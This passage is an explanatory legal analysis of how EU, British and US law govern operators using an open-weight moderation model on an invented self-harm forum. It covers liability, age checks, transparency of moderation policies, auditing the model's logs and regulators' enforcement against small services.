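The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models but exempts open-source models from much of the paperwork. A developer that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. It loses the exemption if its model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

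The gpt-oss models are probably below that line. According to OpenAI's model card, training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At the chip's top speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, about 10¹⁵ operations a second, this comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. None of the duties on open models below the line concerns the policies that operators later write.

The forum's owners are "deployers", the Act's term for those who use an AI system in their work. Moderating a forum isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the stricter duties for those uses won't apply to the forum even when they take effect. Lawmakers have delayed those duties until December 2027 and August 2028, and EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) criticises the delay on behalf of digital-rights groups.

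Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also contained two bans that no operator's policy can override. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes one as covering AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other as covering systems that make child sexual abuse material. The version agreed in May applied to systems made to produce such material and to systems placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026).

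gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't make images, but an operator could use it to check what people ask an image generator to draw. If the operator's policy forgot to mention nude pictures of real people, the operator would have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable measures. Here the law supplies a rule whether or not the operator wrote one. It wouldn't do so for the companion chatbot in the earlier example, because a romantic text message to a 14-year-old isn't an image of anybody.

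### Suing the developer in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm from a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, so the directive doesn't cover the original release, though it could cover a later version or a new service built on it.

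The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who gives away a classifier is therefore not liable under it, and a non-profit such as ROOST usually wouldn't be either. OpenAI's position is less clear because it gives away the weights but sells related services, so a court would have to decide whether the release was part of that business. If a company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, an injured person can sue the company but not the model's maker.

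Even without the exemption, the developer would have a good defence in the self-harm case. The maker of a component isn't liable when the defect comes from the design of the product that contains it, and gpt-oss-safeguard passed the instructions because the forum's policy allowed them. A claimant would have a better case against the developer if the policy had banned instructions and the model had missed them. The forum's members also may not be able to use the directive at all, because it doesn't treat information, such as the text of a post, as a product.

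### Britain covers small forums and some lawful content

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires far more of small services. Every provider of a service where people can see one another's posts must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it, handle complaints and keep records. Small providers aren't exempt, though a provider's size affects what is proportionate.

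Encouraging or assisting serious self-harm became a "priority offence" under the Act on 8 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*. The forum's owners must therefore take steps to prevent members from encountering such posts, as well as remove them after a complaint. In its *Statement* (2026), Ofcom told providers to redo their risk assessments and give suicide and self-harm a single combined risk level.

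The offence requires intent, so the woman who described her own past almost certainly didn't commit it, but the member who wrote instructions may have. Ofcom (2026) explained that, under the similar offence for suicide, specific, practical information about methods is likely to be illegal if the person posting it intends to assist suicide.

Intent is difficult for a policy-following model to judge. CoPE was trained without any rules about an author's intentions, whereas British law requires providers to judge whether they have reasonable grounds to infer intent. A platform's owners could instead ban all instructions, a rule that would be broader than the offence but much easier for a model to apply.

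The Act also covers content that is legal for adults. If children are likely to use the forum, the owners must prevent them from seeing material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Section 12 requires the owners to use highly effective age checks to do this, unless their terms ban such material for all users.

The operator's own policy thus changes its legal duties. The self-harm forum has to check ages because it allows instructions for self-harm, while a recovery forum that bans them for all users doesn't need age checks for that content. The recovery forum can't publish the ban and then give its model a looser policy, because the Act requires it to consistently apply its terms on protecting children.

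The Act may also slow down the quick policy edits these models allow, because a provider has to reassess the risks before making a significant change to the design or operation of its service. Fixing a typo in the policy wouldn't count, but deleting the rule against instructions probably would. The terms must also explain what kind of automated detection the service uses to meet its safety duties, when it is used and how it works. A general description would probably be enough, so users may never see the exact policy the model receives.

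OpenAI doesn't provide the forum, so these duties don't fall on it. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* lists OpenAI only for ChatGPT Search.

### A real forum, and how its case ended

Ofcom has already taken action against a far more dangerous forum, one dedicated to suicide. It doesn't name the site, which has reportedly been linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) and its later announcements record these steps:

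| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Ofcom opens the investigation, its first under the Act |
| 1 July 2025 | The forum blocks visitors with British internet addresses |
| 4 November 2025 | The charity Samaritans reports a copy of the site that people in Britain can still reach |
| 13 May 2026 | Ofcom fines the provider £950,000 |
| 20 July 2026 | Ofcom announces that it has no further legal routes |

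The provider is in the United States and had argued that British law didn't apply. Ofcom disagreed, because people in Britain could use the site and it presented a material risk of significant harm to them. A message on the forum's homepage, quoted by Computer Weekly, claimed the protection of the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the American constitution.

Ofcom also had unusually strong evidence that the provider knew about the illegal posts, because the provider had pinned or reposted many of the instructional guides.

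When Ofcom imposed the fine, registered British members could still log in without disguising their location. The forum then closed that gap, which effectively ended the breach in Britain. Ofcom therefore no longer had grounds to ask a court to make internet providers block the site, because an unpaid fine isn't enough for such an order. Neither Ofcom nor a British court can close a website worldwide through this process. Ofcom also couldn't bring criminal proceedings, because it had already imposed a fine.

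By 20 July the provider had not paid. Ofcom (2026) acknowledged that people could still get in by disguising their location, and said it was reviewing its powers with the government. Campaigners condemned the outcome, according to *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026).

No rule-following software would have made this provider comply. But the case suggests that if Ofcom objected to the invented forum's policy, the forum's owners could block British visitors and keep the policy for everyone else.

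A court order would be no better at reaching the model. If a site is still breaking the law, a court can require third parties such as payment companies and advertisers to stop serving it. That might conceivably include a hosting company that rented the model to the forum, but if the forum's owners had downloaded the weights, OpenAI would have no service to withdraw.

### The United States protects the forum and perhaps the developer

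Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what somebody else posted. This protects the forum's owners from most lawsuits over the instructions, whatever their policy allows. It doesn't cover federal crimes or anything the owners write themselves, such as a guide.

States can punish some of the members. *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) involved a man who had urged people he met online to kill themselves. Minnesota's highest court struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide because it violated free speech, but upheld the ban on assisting suicide, which can include giving instructions. Much detailed discussion of self-harm would be lawful under that approach.

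Section 230 also has a less familiar provision that protects those who give others the technical means to block objectionable material. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court applied it to Kaspersky, whose security software had blocked Zango's programs. A model developer might rely on it if someone complained that the model had wrongly removed a post. But the court noted that Kaspersky's software connected to the company's servers for updates, so the provision may not cover a downloaded model that never contacts its developer.

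Anyone suing because the model failed to catch something would probably have to rely on product liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a companion chatbot. The judge let a claim against Google proceed on the theory that it had supplied a component of the chatbot. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the theory. The theory would be harder to apply to a filter that correctly followed somebody else's instructions.

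Federal law does impose some specific duties on small services. An operator that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to NCMEC, although it doesn't have to search for it. A knowing and wilful failure to report can cost even a small provider $600,000 the first time. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms for users' posts to offer a process for removing intimate images published without consent. They must remove an image, including an AI-generated one, within 48 hours of a valid request.

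State laws on companion chatbots come closer to prescribing part of an operator's policy. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, to refer at-risk users to crisis services and to publish details of the protocol. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York also requires a protocol for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm, and its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

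These laws bind whoever offers the chatbot to the public, including a three-person company using downloaded models. They wouldn't apply to a forum where only people post. If the forum's owners added a chatbot to keep lonely members company, they would need a protocol for the chatbot, but their policy for members' posts would stay the same.

The forum's position in the three places looks like this:

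| | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions | Legality depends on the country | Illegal if meant to encourage or assist serious self-harm | Mostly protected, unless they amount to a crime such as assisting suicide |
| Showing lawful discussion of methods to children | No DSA duty for a small firm | Age checks if it encourages, promotes or gives instructions | No general duty in the federal laws above |
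| Who can act | National regulators and courts | Ofcom and courts | Mainly prosecutors, against the person who posted |
| The model's developer | Possible product claim, with strong defences | No duty for a forum it doesn't provide | Product claim untested, possible immunity |

### A policy against criticising the owner

An operator can also use a policy-following model to remove speech that nobody outside the company would call harmful, for example by including the rule "C1: any post that criticises the owner" in its policy.

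In the EU, even a small platform would have to publish the rule and cite it whenever it removed a post. An owner who kept C1 secret and told users that they had broken a rule on "harassment" would violate the DSA. Publishing C1 might not be enough, since operators must also apply their restrictions with regard for users' freedom of expression. It is unclear how far this limits a private hobby forum. A very large platform would also have to consider C1 when assessing risks to free expression and public debate.

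British law depends much more on size. Sections 71 and 72 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* require the largest platforms to apply their terms consistently and to remove posts only as those terms allow, with some exceptions for illegal and harmful content. Ofcom puts a service in this category if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million monthly users in Britain, or more than 7 million if users can also share posts. X and Reddit qualify. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* expects final versions of the relevant codes and guidance by mid-2027, so these rules weren't yet fully working in December 2026.

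They don't forbid C1. A large platform that openly banned criticism of its owner would be acting within its terms when it removed such posts. Section 72 would even require it to have systems for removing them, because platforms in this category must enforce the bans in their own terms. (Separate duties to protect journalism and content of democratic importance might save some of the posts.)

A small British forum only has to tell users that, if it breaks its own terms by removing a post, they can sue for breach of contract. Users would have little to sue over if those terms let the owner delete anything.

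American law gives the owner the most freedom. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression that the First Amendment protects. Section 230 would also stop most lawsuits. If the owner advertised the platform as open to all criticism and secretly ran C1, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could try to challenge the promise as deceptive.

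The two American protections, the First Amendment and Section 230, can conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, they fall outside Section 230, which covers only what other people say. An operator that argues its policy expresses its own values may therefore lose some Section 230 protection when the policy promotes something dangerous.

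All these rules are weaker if the model only flags posts. An owner could leave criticism online and receive a daily list of the people who wrote it. The DSA would not require a statement of reasons, because the platform would have restricted nothing. European and British data protection law would still limit such a list, especially if it recorded political opinions, but the critics would have to find out about the list before they could object.

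### What the model's recorded reasoning can contribute

The DSA's statement of reasons is the most obvious use for the reasoning that gpt-oss-safeguard writes. Article 17 requires several kinds of information, and the model's record can supply only some of them:

| The statement must give | The model's record can supply | The operator must add |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction | Nothing | Whether it removed, hid or demoted the post, and for how long |
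| The facts | The relevant passage | Whether another user had reported it |
| The rule and why the post breaks it | A rule number and a draft explanation | A check that the rule exists and applies |
| The use of automation | The model's verdict | Whether a person also reviewed the post |
| Ways to challenge the decision | Nothing | Where to complain or sue |

The model's reasoning can mention rules that aren't in the policy, so an operator who pasted it into a notice without reading it might give a false reason. A short explanation checked against the policy would be safer and easier for the user to understand.

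An operator should keep the exact policy, the post, the model version and settings, the threshold and the action taken, because these are more useful for an audit than the reasoning. With open weights, an auditor can then rerun the case years later, which may be impossible with a hosted model that its developer has since replaced.

The auditor can also test for a hidden version of C1 by collecting removed posts that criticise the owner, changing only the owner's name to that of another businessman, and running them again. If most of the posts now pass, the system is treating the owner specially, even if its written reasoning gives a different cause. The test would need to include any filters that run before or after the model, because the owner could hide the rule in one of those.

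Posts about self-harm reveal information about people's health, which European and British law protects strictly, so the forum shouldn't store them for longer than it needs to. Old versions of the policy contain no personal data, so the forum can keep them indefinitely.

A log can also become evidence against the operator. An operator doesn't lose its protection under the DSA merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content. But if someone read an entry in the forum's log identifying a post that tells a child how to hurt herself, and did nothing, the owners would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know. An operator that turns off the reasoning to avoid this also loses evidence that might show it acted in good faith.

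### Where the law sets a minimum

The law comes closest to a uniform minimum standard on sexual images of children, which are illegal in all three places. It is becoming more specific about how operators must find them. Ofcom's new measures, described in the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*, would require certain services to use automated tools to detect previously unknown images. If Parliament approves them, the measures should take effect from early 2027. Ofcom is also considering whether to order some services to use particular technologies, which would let the regulator choose the classifier.

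All three jurisdictions also have rules against intimate images published without consent. American platforms must take them down on request, the EU now bans tools for making them with AI, and Britain treats sharing them as a priority offence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (2026) reports that since 30 September Ofcom has expected platforms to use hash matching, or something equally effective, against these images.

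European, British and American law differ on self-harm, however. Britain sets a minimum standard for adults, based on intent, and a stricter one for children. The EU lets member states define the offence and exempts small firms from the DSA's duty to protect minors. In the United States, operators set almost all the rules for lawful posts, although those running companion chatbots in California or New York must have a protocol for self-harm.

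The 1,200-calorie post is lawful in all three places, and no law discussed here requires the operator of an adult bodybuilding forum to remove it. In Britain, the operator of a forum that children use would have to consider whether such posts promote an eating disorder, but would still make the initial judgment itself. Where the law leaves an operator this much discretion, the only limits on what it allows may be its own judgment and a model's safety prior or a copied template.

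### Enforcement against small services

Regulators have powers over small services but use them on only a few. Ofcom oversees more than 100,000 companies, according to its *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*. In the Act's first 18 months, it investigated more than 100 platforms and fined 10 providers a total of more than £6 million. Investigations take a long time, so Ofcom often tries persuasion first.

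Since 2024 Ofcom has had a taskforce for small but risky services, including sites about self-harm and eating disorders. Ofcom's *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* reports success with nine sites that mainly host harmful material, of which two added age checks and seven blocked users in Britain.

Around the start of December 2026, Ofcom fined four pornography providers a total of £875,000 for lacking age checks or ignoring its questions. All their sites have blocked British users, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*.

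The maximum fine for a small provider is much higher in Britain than under the DSA. A DSA fine can't exceed 6% of a provider's yearly turnover, which for the invented forum is €1,200. In Britain the limit is £18 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is greater, so the same two people could in theory owe £18 million. Ofcom would set a much smaller fine because it has to take the provider's size into account, but that may not reassure a volunteer reading the Act for the first time. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, records complaints from the Act's supporters, who call its enforcement a paper tiger, and from critics, who say the Act frightens small, low-risk forums.

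Both complaints can be true. Ofcom can find the owners of a careful recovery forum in Manchester, who may close it rather than risk a mistake, while the owners of a reckless forum abroad can ignore a fine.

European enforcement has concentrated on large platforms, which the European Commission supervises itself. Its first DSA fine, in December 2025, was €120 million against X. National regulators are responsible for small services. In May 2025, the Commission decided to take five member states to court because they hadn't properly appointed a regulator or given it the necessary powers.

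In the United States, enforcement depends largely on private lawsuits and state attorneys general. New Mexico had good reason to sue Meta, but a lawyer paid from the damages has little reason to sue a forum that earns €20,000 a year, and an attorney general has larger companies to pursue.

When Ofcom has pursued a small foreign service, the usual result has been a block on British visitors. This protects most people in Britain, including children who would not think to disguise their location, but the operator keeps its policy and members elsewhere see the same posts as before.
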